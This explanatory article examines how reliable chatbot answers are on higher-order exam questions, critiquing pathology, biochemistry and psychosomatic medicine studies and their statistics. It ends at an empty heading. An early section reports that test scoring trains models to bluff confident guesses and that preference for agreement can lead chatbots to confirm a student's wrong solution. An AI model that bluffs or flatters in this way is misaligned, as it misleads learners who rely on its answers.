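# How reliable chatbot answers are on higher-order problems in school and medical education

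## What higher-order problems and self-regulated learning are, and how answers are marked

Since late 2022, students at school and in medical training have used chatbots such as ChatGPT to solve set problems and check homework. Many of these problems require reasoning as well as recall, and students working at home often have no teacher to check the answers. Researchers have therefore tested chatbots on exam questions from several subjects. Their results are hard to compare because they used different kinds of question and different criteria for a correct answer.

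### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical model fitted to a very large body of text. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick involves chance, so a token with a probability of 0.7 comes up about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in practice the answers can still differ. A student who types the same question twice may well get two different answers, and according to *The Evaluation of Generative AI Should Include Repetition to Assess Stability* they can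 contradict each other completely.

Some of these answers are hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false, invented or in conflict with the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper attributes such errors partly to training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot predict one from the rest of its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first round of training.

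Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know", but most tests of models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing beats admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost a point, the guess would average 2*p* − 1 points and would be the better choice only when *p* was above one half. Developers who tune their models to tests without such a penalty are in effect training them to bluff, much as exams without one encourage students to.

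This explanation is probably incomplete. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two others. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The other is that human raters, whose judgments guide later training, tend to prefer responses that agree with them. That tendency matters when a student asks the chatbot to confirm their own wrong solution.

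Many newer chatbots run on reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before giving a final answer. These steps help most when a problem has several parts and an early mistake would make the later parts wrong. Reasoning models can still hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues' analysis of hallucination covers them too.

### Questions that take more than recall

Teachers who want to sort exam questions by the thinking they require mostly use Bloom's taxonomy. Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, began it so that universities could share test questions. His group published it in 1956, and a second group revised it in 2001. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, defines the six revised levels:

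- **Remember:** retrieve knowledge from long-term memory.
- **Understand:** work out what a text, a talk or a picture means.
- **Apply:** carry out a procedure in a given situation.
- **Analyse:** take material apart and find how the parts relate.
- **Evaluate:** judge by criteria and standards.
- **Create:** put elements together into something new.

The levels run roughly from simple to complex, but Krathwohl allows them to overlap. For example, explaining something ("understand") can be harder than carrying out a routine procedure ("apply").

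*Assessment of Higher Ordered Thinking in Medical Education* counts a question as higher-order if the student must apply, analyse or judge, and cannot answer it from recall alone. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place* treats "apply" as an intermediate level and reserves "high" for the top three levels. Two studies that report results on higher-order questions may therefore have tested rather different things.

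Iron-deficiency anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells caused by a lack of iron, can supply questions at several levels:

- **Recall:** Which blood test reflects the body's stores of iron? (Ferritin.)
- **Application:** A 68-year-old man has been tired for three months. His haemoglobin is low, his red cells are small and his ferritin is very low. What kind of anaemia does he have, and what should his doctor look for? (Iron deficiency; a source of bleeding, above all in the gut.)
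- **Evaluation:** His doctor plans to prescribe iron tablets and do nothing else. Is this a good plan? (No. The tablets may correct the blood count while a bleeding tumour goes unnoticed.)

The application question describes a patient, as medical exam questions often do. *Comparison of the level of cognitive processing*, a study of 4,800 Dutch medical test questions, classed 98.1% of the case-based questions as higher-order, compared with 33.7% of the rest. A patient description is therefore a good sign that a question is higher-order, but many higher-order questions don't have one.

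All of this describes how the question's writer intended it to be answered. A student who saw the same case in last week's lecture can answer from memory, and *Examining Bloom’s Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions* starts by observing that students may perceive questions differently from the people who wrote them. The gap between the intended and actual way of answering could be even wider for a chatbot. Outside researchers usually cannot tell whether its training text contained the question or a close copy. "Higher-order" describes what a question demands of a student, and a correct answer from a chatbot is weak evidence that it met that demand in the same way.

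For the quality of the answer there is another scale. John Biggs and Kevin Collis developed the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of Observed Learning Outcomes) from students' own responses and published it in 1982. It ranks answers by how well their parts connect. Here are answers at each level to the application question about the tired man:

| SOLO level | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
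| Prestructural | Misses the task | "He is tired because he is 68." |
| Unistructural | Uses one relevant fact | "His ferritin is low." |
| Multistructural | Lists several facts without connecting them | "His ferritin is low, his red cells are small and he is tired." |
| Relational | Joins the facts into a coherent whole | "His iron has run out, so his marrow makes small cells with too little haemoglobin, which explains the tiredness. He may be losing blood from the gut." |
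| Extended abstract | Draws a general principle from the case | The relational answer, plus: "In any patient, treating a deficiency without finding its cause can hide a disease." |

Bloom's levels usually classify the question, while SOLO levels classify the answer. The University of Auckland's *Cognitive Processes in asTTle* (2004), a technical report on a New Zealand school test, illustrates the difference with Picasso's painting *Guernica*. A pupil can respond with great depth to the supposedly low-level "Describe the subject matter" and very superficially to "What is your opinion?" A chatbot can also give a superficial answer to a hard question.

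This division has exceptions. In the New Zealand test, panels of teachers sorted the questions, rather than the answers, by SOLO level. *Assessing ChatGPT's Mastery of Bloom's Taxonomy Using Psychosomatic Medicine Exam Questions* (Herrmann-Werner, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2024) used Bloom's levels to classify the errors in a model's answers. By contrast, *Applicability of ChatGPT in Assisting to Solve Higher Order Problems in Pathology* (Sinha, Deb Roy and colleagues, 2023) followed the usual practice of giving each answer a SOLO level.

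### Studying without a teacher

Self-regulated learning is learning in which students set their own goals, monitor their progress and check their own results. The best-known account is by the American psychologist Barry Zimmerman, and his model is one of six that *A Review of Self-regulated Learning* (Panadero, 2017) compares. *Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner* (Zimmerman, 2002) divides the process into planning (which he calls forethought), performance and self-reflection. In planning, students analyse the task, set goals and choose a strategy. During performance, they use the strategy and track their progress. In self-reflection, they compare the result with a standard and ask why it turned out as it did, and their conclusions shape the next round of planning. Zimmerman gives the example of Tracy, a high school student who does little of this. She has a mathematics exam in two weeks, but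 she sets no goals, plans no study time and cannot tell how well prepared she is.

A wrong chatbot answer does different harm in each phase. If Tracy asks a chatbot how to solve a type of equation while she is planning, and the method it gives is wrong, she will practise the wrong method. During performance, a false step from the chatbot can end up in her own working, and because the text around it reads smoothly, little prompts her to stop. An error may do the most harm during self-reflection. If Tracy has solved a problem correctly and compares her solution with a wrong one from the chatbot, she will mark hers as wrong. She already blames her difficulties on a lack of mathematical ability, an explanation Zimmerman describes as very damaging to motivation, and the supposed mistake will seem to confirm it.

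Some errors are easy to catch. Zimmerman mentions students who check a subtraction by adding. If a chatbot gives 503 − 278 = 235, a student who adds 278 to 235 gets 513 instead of 503 and can see that the answer is wrong. The question about the tired man has no such reverse operation. To check an answer to it, a student needs a textbook, a teacher or the knowledge the exercise was meant to build.

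Many students do not check much anyway. The title of *Solving the Self-regulated Learning Problem* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a test of ChatGPT on Taiwanese school mathematics, refers to the trouble students have regulating their own study at home. This trouble is clear in flipped classrooms, where students meet new material at home through videos and readings, and use class time for discussion and problems. *Students' engagement challenges in the pre-class phase of flipped classrooms* (Alsiyabi, Kamsin and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies published since 2020 and lists obstacles including low self-discipline, poor time management, slow feedback from teachers and the inability to ask questions while watching a video. *How Do Blended Biochemistry Classes Influence Students' Academic Performance* cites an instructor who found that about a quarter of the students in an earlier flipped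 course had watched none of the lectures.

Zheng, Ward and Stanulis (2019), in *Self-regulated learning in a competency-based and flipped learning environment*, looked at the phases separately. They interviewed 26 medical students at Michigan State University, whose course assigned 15 hours of online material a week. Twenty-four described some planning and 24 some reflection, but only six described monitoring their learning as they studied. The figure for reflection makes the students look better than they were, since only five tested themselves; the other 19 had changed their study habits in response to broader signs that the old ones were failing. The true number who monitored their learning may be higher than six, because students in interviews report only what they think to mention and the researchers counted only organising, summarising and applying as monitoring. Still, these students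 had a long record of academic success, so the average 14-year-old probably doesn't check their learning more than they did.

A chatbot seems well suited to filling this gap because it replies immediately and at any hour, but it may also take over the checking. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) compared learners who had help from ChatGPT with learners who had help from human teachers. The ChatGPT group centred their work on the chatbot, while the teachers prompted learners to move more between getting oriented in the task and evaluating their work. The paper uses "metacognitive laziness" to describe the risk that learners leave the effort of monitoring their own thinking to the machine. Over-reliance, a related term, means accepting a chatbot's answer when checking would have shown it to be wrong, or letting the chatbot replace one's own work. Older tutoring programs followed a fixed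 plan of guidance, whereas a chatbot leaves learners to decide when to rely on it, as *RelianceScope* (2026) notes, and that decision itself requires self-regulation.

Chatbots can also support self-regulation if they are designed to. In *Empowering student self-regulated learning and science education through ChatGPT*, Ng, Tan and Leung (2024) studied 74 Hong Kong secondary students. For three weeks, some used a ChatGPT-based study assistant and the others used a chatbot with scripted replies. The ChatGPT group did better on science knowledge and motivation. The study did not compare either chatbot with a teacher.

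### Four ways to mark an answer

In an invented example, a chatbot answers the application question about the tired man: "He has iron-deficiency anaemia. His low ferritin shows that his red cells are breaking up faster than his marrow can replace them." The diagnosis is right, but the explanation is wrong because it describes haemolytic anaemia, a different disease. Low ferritin means that the iron stores are empty.

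The score for this answer depends on how it is marked. If the answer key, the solution fixed in advance, contains only the diagnosis, the answer earns full marks. An expert marking out of five might allot two points to the diagnosis, one to reading the ferritin correctly and two to advising a search for bleeding, and the answer would get two. A separate mark for the explanation would be zero. If the chatbot gave the same answer in ten runs out of ten, it would score perfectly on consistency. The answer might even rate as relational on the SOLO scale because it links a finding to a cause, and SOLO rates how the parts of an answer are connected, not whether they are true.

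Marking against a key is quick and requires little judgement from the marker, so it suits multiple-choice exams. However, blind guessing gets an average of one in five questions right when each has five options. Graded scores give credit for partly correct work but depend on the marker's judgement, so careful studies use several markers and report inter-rater reliability, which is how closely the markers agree. Markers who share a faulty key can still agree on wrong scores. An average score also doesn't show what went wrong. For example, four out of five may mean that an answer missed a detail or that it was excellent except for one dangerous sentence.

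The explanation should be marked separately because students learn from it. A student who copies the diagnosis above into a homework sheet will have the right answer, but if they also believe the sentence about ferritin, they could misdiagnose a later patient.

Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, because a model's total score can stay nearly the same while its individual answers change. *Performance of large language models* (2026) reports five attempts by several older models at a 335-question exam in radiation and cancer biology. GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% every time. Between 21% and 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT-4 on the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment* (2023), the model answered 129 of 191 questions correctly on all three attempts and 24 incorrectly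 on all three, and its answers to the other 38 varied. Newer models can also be inconsistent. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) ran GPT-5.1 with software tools four times on 200 questions about a scientific simulator. For 59% of the questions, the model was right on some runs and wrong on others. Those questions are very different from school homework, so the percentage should not be applied to homework.

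An answer deserves somewhat more trust if the chatbot gives it each time the question is repeated. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025), GPT-4 gave the same answer in all ten trials on 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong. A changing answer is therefore a useful warning, but a consistent one can still be wrong. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool* (2025) put 30 questions on orthodontic radiology to the chatbot 30 times each. It answered seven correctly every time and four incorrectly every time.

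Repeated sampling, which means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, does not always improve accuracy. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If the model gives the right one in 60% of runs, the majority of five independent runs will be right about 68% of the time. If it gives the right one in only 30% of runs, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

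When a chatbot answers the same question many times, markers must decide how many of the answers have to be correct. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) put each question to its models 100 times and compared several rules. One rule requires all 100 answers to be correct, another requires 90, and one common in computer science counts a question as solved if any answer is correct. Most students ask a question only once, so the measure closest to their experience is first-attempt accuracy, the share of problems that a chatbot solves without hints, corrections or a second try.

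## One hundred reasoning questions in pathology

Pathology is the study of how disease changes cells, tissues and body fluids, and its exam questions often ask students to explain a finding as well as name it. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Sinha and colleagues asked the chatbot 100 such questions, drawn at random from one Indian pathology department's question bank. The questions covered 11 areas, from general pathology to the nervous system, and resembled those Indian medical students see in their second and third years.

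Three pathologists then marked each printed answer from zero to five against an answer key prepared in advance. The median score was 4.08, and the middle half of the scores lay between 4 and 4.33. On the SOLO scale, which rates how well the parts of an answer connect, 86 answers were relational, 12 were multistructural and two were prestructural. Sinha and colleagues put the chatbot's performance at roughly 80% and concluded that it could help students with reasoning questions.

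This was an impressive result for a free program in early 2023. But a score of four out of five does not mean that 80% of the answers were correct, and the difference matters to a student who has nobody to ask.

### What a score of four hides

An average score of four out of five could mean that 80 answers are perfect and 20 are worthless, or that all 100 answers lose one point. In the first case a student should worry that any given answer might be useless, and in the second that every answer has a flaw. The narrow middle range of the scores suggests that Sinha and colleagues' results were much closer to the second case. Their significance tests confirm this, although they ran them for another purpose.

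They used a one-sample median test to check whether the typical score differed from 5 or from 4. The printed results match those of an exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test subtracts the hypothetical value, say 5, from each score, ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the true median were 5 and the scores were spread symmetrically around it, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so a very lopsided split between the two sums would be improbable. The p-value is the probability, under those assumptions, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

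Five scores can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns of plus and minus signs. The two most extreme patterns are all plus and all minus, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With five questions, the test therefore cannot show a significant difference from 5, even if every answer scores zero.

Sinha and colleagues described the scores in hepatobiliary pathology (the liver and bile ducts) and nervous system pathology as similar to 5, although the nervous system median was 4. Each of these topics had five questions. Cardiovascular pathology had eight, and its median of 4.25 was slightly below the hepatobiliary median of 4.33. Its scores counted as significantly different from 5 only because there were more of them.

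The test against 5 has a further problem in all 11 areas. Five is the top of the scale, so no difference can be positive. The p-value therefore depends only on how many answers scored below 5, not on how far below. Eight answers scoring 4.9 would give the same p-value as eight answers scoring 1.

| Area | Questions | Median score | Printed p-value against 5 | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
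| Nervous system | 5 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| Hepatobiliary | 5 | 4.33 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| Musculoskeletal | 6 | 4.25 | 0.03 | 0.0313 |
| Cardiovascular | 8 | 4.25 | 0.008 | 0.0078 |
| Respiratory | 9 | 4.17 | 0.004 | 0.0039 |
| Female genital tract and breast | 12 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The p-values imply that at least 99 of the 100 answers lost marks with at least one of the three pathologists. In each of the nine areas with 5 to 12 questions, the printed p-value is the lowest possible, which can happen only if every answer scored below 5. General pathology had 15 questions and haematology had 16, and both have p-values below 0.0001, which requires at least 15 imperfect answers in each.

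Very few answers were worthless, though. The standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread, are 1.21 for respiratory pathology and 1.12 for the genitourinary tract, about two to six times as large as in most other areas. A single answer scoring below 1 in each of these two areas would account for this, and these were probably the two prestructural answers. The standard deviation printed for the nervous system is even larger, 2.27, but that must be a misprint, because it would give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.8, well past the top of the scale. The printed interval, 3.63 to 4.31, fits a standard deviation of 0.27.

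Sinha and colleagues did not report why the other answers lost marks, so readers cannot tell harmless omissions from false statements that a student might learn. The SOLO levels do not show the difference either, because SOLO does not measure accuracy, even though Sinha and colleagues credit ChatGPT with "a relational level of accuracy".

The study has other limitations. No students answered the same questions, so readers cannot tell whether 4.08 would be a good mark in that department. The study also included no recall questions, so it cannot show whether the chatbot did worse on reasoning than on recall. The researchers scored only one answer to each question, though they acknowledged that a small change in wording could produce a different response.

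### Why agreement between markers is not enough

The three pathologists agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.975 out of a possible 1. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between markers. The published figure is for the average of the three pathologists' scores. The figure for a single pathologist is about 0.93, which is still high. The two very bad answers help raise the correlation because they widen the spread between answers.

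High agreement shows that the pathologists applied the key in the same way, but the key could still be wrong. They could also share a scoring habit, such as giving a four to any answer that is fluent and mostly right.

There are hints of such a habit in similar studies. Ghosh and Bir (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Ability to Solve Higher-Order Questions*, ran a very similar test in biochemistry a month later. They took 200 questions from a bank for first-year medical students in India. Half were open questions that asked for reasoning or justification, and half were multiple-choice, for which ChatGPT also had to explain its choice. Two biochemists marked the first answer to each question from zero to five. The median was 4.0 and the mean 3.98, compared with a mean of 4.01 in pathology. In a third test on the same scale, described in the review *Large language models for neurology*, physiologists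 gave three chatbots a mean mark of 3.9 for their answers to 20 essay questions on neurophysiology.

The chatbots of 2023 may have been equally good at all three subjects, but the scale may also have made their scores similar. An answer with a small flaw cannot get a five, and a three seems harsh for an answer that is mostly right, so many different answers will get a four.

Average scores in Ghosh and Bir's study also varied by topic. Basic biochemistry averaged 4.70, while cancer and immunity averaged 3.33 and laboratory tests 3.37. A test across all the topics found no significant difference (p = 0.39), but each topic had few scores, perhaps fewer than stated. A standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores. For the whole study, the printed standard error of 0.07 and standard deviation of 0.70 imply 100 scores, not 200. The same calculation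 gives about half the stated number in nine of the 11 topics, and in the other two the printed standard deviations look like misprints. The markers' scores may therefore cover only half of the questions.

Markers agree much less when they judge reasoning without an answer key. *Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Waqas, Ullah and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) on 15 open-ended questions at the level of specialist licensing exams. Eleven pathologists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria, without knowing which model had written it. Five criteria concerned the quality of the text, such as accuracy and depth, and seven concerned types of diagnostic reasoning, such as working through a fixed sequence of steps or updating probabilities as evidence comes in.

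On average, only 49% of the pathologists chose the most common score for a given answer and criterion. This figure is not directly comparable with an intraclass correlation, because it counts a four and a five simply as a disagreement. Some criteria also fitted the questions poorly. Pattern recognition, for example, hardly applies to a question about molecular changes without an image. Several pathologists thought the models' low marks for heuristic reasoning (relying on rules of thumb from experience) might reflect a proper reluctance to jump to conclusions.

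Waqas and colleagues divided each score by five to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the results misleading when read as percentages. The lowest mark was 1, so the worst possible answer scored 0.2. A mark of 3, halfway between the worst and the best, scored 0.6 instead of 0.5.

One remedy is to ask experts what they would do with the material as well as how they rate it. Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, did this with exam questions written by GPT-4. Teachers scored 260 questions from 1 to 5 for clarity and accuracy, and decided whether to keep, edit or discard each one. They kept 41.5% unchanged, edited 33.1% and discarded 25.4%. Teachers could usefully sort chatbot answers the same way, deciding whether each is fit to give to a student, needs correcting first or should be discarded.

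### Board-style questions and human rivals

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of the short scale, since an answer is either right or wrong. But the result depends heavily on where the questions come from.

In *Evaluation of ChatGPT's Pathology Knowledge using Board-Style Questions*, Geetha, Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 on 258 questions that American trainee pathologists use to prepare for their specialist ("board") exams. The model got 57% right, while users of the question bank, mostly trainees, averaged 63%. The researchers described the model's knowledge as considerably below that of trainees, but the gap was about 15 questions and not statistically significant (p = 0.209).

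Du, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in Pathology*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-4 150 questions from PathologyOutlines, a popular reference website, in three sessions between June 2023 and January 2024. GPT-4 averaged 82%. Fourteen trainees at two Philadelphia hospitals averaged 51% on the same questions, although they had only 48 seconds per question and could not look anything up.

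Both groups used GPT-4 and left out questions with images, yet their results differ by 25 percentage points. Du and colleagues suggest that differences in design, questions and prompts may explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 had seen some of the website's questions in training. Wu and Tsang (2024), in *Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Medical Education*, tested the older and generally weaker GPT-3.5 on 543 questions from several online banks. It got 75% right, far more than GPT-4 did in Geetha and colleagues' test. So a student who reads that a chatbot "scores 80% in pathology" can't infer much about how it will do on a different set of questions.

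None of these three studies sorted its questions by the kind of thinking they required. Geetha et al. and Du et al. sorted theirs by difficulty, based on how many people answered correctly. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 68% on easy questions to 37% on difficult ones in Geetha et al., and from roughly 90% to between 59% and 71% in Du et al. But a question that tests an obscure fact can be difficult without requiring higher-order thinking.

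One question in Du and colleagues' test is difficult in a way that does involve reasoning. A homeless man with alcoholism has a chronic cough, and the laboratory grows a rod-shaped bacterium with slimy colonies from his sputum. These findings fit *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia in such patients. However, the bacterium also gives a positive indole test, which points to its rarer relative *Klebsiella oxytoca*. GPT-4 chose *K. pneumoniae* in all three sessions, and so did all 14 trainees. They gave more weight to the familiar picture than to the indole result, which decided the answer. If a student had checked this answer with a classmate, the classmate would probably have agreed.

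Wu and Tsang sorted GPT-3.5's 137 wrong answers by type, which Sinha and colleagues had not done. The largest group, 41%, were factual errors or hallucinations. (Wu and Tsang later give this share as 53%, but only 41% fits with the shares of the other groups.) One such error was in a question about alpha thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder in which people lack one or more of their four alpha-globin genes. The model's answer was that losing three causes hydrops fetalis, which is usually fatal around birth. Hydrops fetalis results from losing all four, while losing three causes the much milder haemoglobin H disease.

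The remaining 59% of the errors were closer to failures of judgement:

- **Laboratory values (20%):** The model overlooked what a result meant. For instance, it failed to see that a urine pH of 4.0 was abnormally low, even though the question gave the normal range.
- **Ranking (17%):** It failed to pick the most likely, most useful or most important option.
- **Patient management (16%):** It recommended a bone marrow biopsy for a patient whose white cells had more likely risen in reaction to something else.
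- **Limits of tests (6%):** It took a false laboratory result to be part of the disease.

These errors may also explain the low score for laboratory tests in biochemistry. Ghosh and Bir blamed the score on training data that ended in 2021, but the laboratory tests taught in a first-year course change slowly. A general weakness in interpreting results seems at least as likely a cause.

A few studies have compared chatbot answers with those of a qualified pathologist. The best known is by Andrew Wang and colleagues, whose 15 questions Waqas and colleagues later reused. Paxton (2024) reports in the magazine *CAP Today* that pathologists recruited through Twitter wrote new questions, so that they could not have been in any model's training data. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a pathologist who had recently passed the Canadian licensing exam answered the questions, and the recruited pathologists scored the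 answers on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5 outscored the pathologist on nine of the 15 questions, although the difference in average scores was not significant. GPT-4 outscored both GPT-3.5 and the pathologist on 12 questions.

The comparison was meant to be blind, but the participants correctly identified 95.8% of GPT-3.5's answers, mainly because the answers were long, overly detailed or awkward. Length could also have affected the scores. When asked to describe a fibroadenoma, a benign breast tumour, the pathologist listed three features in 48 words, whereas GPT-4 listed seven and explained each. A marker who counts relevant points will prefer the longer answer, even if the pathologist knew the other four features and thought them unnecessary to include. The result shows that GPT-4 wrote fuller exam answers than one pathologist, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 knew more pathology.

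### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluation of the Performance of Advanced Large Language Models in Laboratory Medicine* reports the most informative of the newer tests, which assessed the models' reasoning as well as their answers. In early 2025, Jung, Kim and colleagues gave 12 models 320 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams for trainee specialists in laboratory medicine, the branch of pathology that deals with tests on blood and other samples. Gemini 2.0 Pro got 80.0% right, GPT-4.5 77.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 74.1%. All three beat the average trainee in five of the six subject areas.

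Four specialists then read the explanations that these three models gave. Only about 2% to 4% of the correct answers lacked sound reasoning, so students could usually learn from the explanation when the answer was correct. Wrong answers most often came from faulty reasoning, which affected 10% to 14% of all questions, and a student cannot tell in advance which explanations are faulty.

Gemini 2.0 Pro still did worse on harder questions, getting 89% of the easy ones right but 68% of those that fewer than three in ten trainees had answered correctly. All the models did worst in transfusion medicine, averaging 39% correct. Roughly 40% to 50% of the three best models' errors there came from not knowing Korean rules and practice. These answers might be right in another country, so a foreign textbook could confirm them to a student who checked.

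These results show clear progress within the same exam. Claude 3.0 Sonnet, released in March 2024, got 53% right, 21 points fewer than its successor released less than a year later. The results cannot be compared directly with Sinha and colleagues' median of 4.08, because the questions, language and marking all differ. Newer models have since replaced all 12, so the scores are already out of date. The method remains useful because specialists read every explanation and trainees had sat the same exam.

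*Pathology Education in the Age of Copilots* (Chatzistamou, 2026), published in the trade magazine *The Pathologist*, recommends that students treat a chatbot's answer like a junior colleague's draft report. If the chatbot calls a pigmented skin lesion a melanoma because the cells look abnormal, the student should ask whether the lesion is symmetrical, whether its cells mature with depth and what else would count against melanoma. This advice is sensible, but it works best for students who already know which features matter.

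Diagnosis in pathology also depends on looking at tissue, which most of the tests above left out. Newer models accept images, with mixed results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*, showed two models microscope images from 459 textbook cases of mouth and jaw disease and asked for a single diagnosis. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right in 31.6% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 18.7%, so a student relying on even the better model would have been misled in more than two-thirds of cases.

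Tools that let a model move around a slide and zoom in can raise accuracy. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025), GPT-5 with such a tool correctly answered 62.5% of 128 questions by professional pathologists, compared with 43.8% for TITAN, a specialised pathology model. These questions required the model to interpret the slide directly, but many other image tests are less strict. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) found that models could solve a substantial share of pathology image questions from the text alone. A correct answer to such a question does not show that the model read the slide, and its description of the tissue may only be a guess based on what such slides usually contain.

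## Psychosomatic medicine questions and the cognitive level of errors

Sinha and colleagues did not report why ChatGPT's pathology answers lost marks. Herrmann-Werner and colleagues studied why GPT-4, a stronger model, made errors in psychosomatic medicine, and sorted those errors by Bloom level. Psychosomatic medicine deals with illnesses in which mind and body affect each other, such as depression, eating disorders and pain without a clear physical cause.

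### From 52 wrong answers to 68 errors

The questions came from 16 exams that medical students in Tübingen, Germany, took at the end of their third year between 2014 and 2022. Each exam had 20 questions with five options. The researchers dropped 13 questions, some because they were ambiguous or needed a picture, which left 307. In March 2023 they gave GPT-4 each question in German with two prompts, using a new session each time. The short prompt told the model to act like a specialist and explain its answer briefly. The detailed prompt told it to consider the options carefully and give detailed reasons.

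GPT-4 got 284 questions right (93%) with the detailed prompt and 278 (91%) with the short one. Its lowest score on any exam was 15 out of 19, and students usually pass with 12 out of 20. The six-question difference between the prompts is weak evidence that asking for careful thought helped, because GPT-4 can change its answer between runs of the same prompt.

Two of the researchers then read the explanations separately and assigned each reasoning error in the wrong answers to a cognitive level, consulting two other experts when they couldn't agree. They counted 68 errors: 29 under "remember", 23 under "understand", 15 under "apply" and one under "evaluate".

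GPT-4 gave only 52 wrong answers, 23 with the detailed prompt and 29 with the short one. (These two numbers also appear among the error counts, but only by coincidence.) The 16 errors beyond those 52 did not come from correct answers, because the researchers found no false or implausible facts in the explanations of those. Some wrong answers must therefore have contained more than one error. For example, an explanation that leaves out one diagnostic criterion and misapplies another would add one error to "remember" and one to "apply". A question that GPT-4 missed with both prompts also counts twice, so the same missing fact could appear twice in the total.

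These counts do not show that recall is GPT-4's weakest skill, because Herrmann-Werner and colleagues did not report how many of the 307 questions required recall, application or analysis. An exam made up mostly of recall questions would produce mostly recall errors. The coding may also assign too many errors to the lower levels. In their examples, the researchers credit GPT-4 with each lower level before naming the one at which it failed, so they seem to have classified each error by the first step that went wrong. Such coding would not show whether GPT-4 could have applied a fact it failed to recall.

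### A missing fact in a fluent diagnosis

One question described a man with ten months of recurrent physical complaints that had no organic cause. The correct diagnosis was undifferentiated somatoform disorder. GPT-4 chose somatization disorder, a similar condition that requires at least two years of symptoms under the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It described the disorder well, explaining that the complaints are persistent, multiple and recurrent, can affect different organs, and usually interfere with daily life, but it didn't mention the two-year requirement.

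This is a higher-order question by the usual definition, because the student has to apply diagnostic criteria to a patient. But Herrmann-Werner and colleagues coded the error as "remember". An error can therefore be at a different cognitive level from the question, and an answer to a higher-order question can fail because one fact is missing. Better reasoning from the criteria GPT-4 listed would not have corrected this diagnosis.

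The label "Remember" describes what was missing from the explanation, but the model may have been able to produce it. The ICD-10 is public and was probably in GPT-4's training data, so the model might have given the two-year rule if asked directly.

A missing or wrong fact can spoil a calculation in the same way. *ChatGPT Passes Radiology Board Exam* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America about two studies led by Rajesh Bhayana, includes a question about the "absolute washout" of a nodule in the adrenal gland. This is the share of an injected contrast agent that has left the nodule by the time of a late scan. The nodule measured 27 before the injection, 88 soon after it and 45 on the late scan. The washout is the fall from 88 to 45 divided by the rise from 27 to 88, or 43/61, which is about 70%. ChatGPT used the wrong formula and so chose the wrong option.

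Herrmann-Werner and colleagues' other categories are less clear-cut. Their example for "understand" is a question about anorexia nervosa. GPT-4 claimed that the body burns more energy at rest when weight is low and less once the patient eats again, which is backwards. The same explanation noted that a starved body becomes very efficient with energy. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had the right fact but failed to connect it to the question. Another coder could have classified the false claim about metabolism under "remember".

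It is debatable whether their example for "apply" is an error. According to the answer key, a depressive episode requires at least 14 days of symptoms. GPT-4 rejected this option on the grounds that two weeks is a rough guideline. The ICD-10's clinical guidelines usually require two weeks, but they allow a shorter period if the symptoms are unusually severe and begin suddenly. GPT-4 still missed the option the examiners wanted, but its comment was more accurate than the coding suggests.

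The only "evaluate" error concerned a woman with back pain who had been off work for seven months and hinted at suicide. With the short prompt, GPT-4 correctly chose inpatient psychosomatic treatment. With the detailed prompt, it chose ending her sick leave immediately, but then explained that nobody should force her back to work immediately because this could worsen her pain.

A student working alone has a fair chance of noticing that last mistake, because the explanation contradicts the chosen option. The somatization answer is more dangerous because it contains no contradiction, so a student who only checks whether the explanation makes sense will accept it. To catch the error, the student has to compare the explanation with the full list of criteria to see what is missing.

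### Questions that students also get wrong

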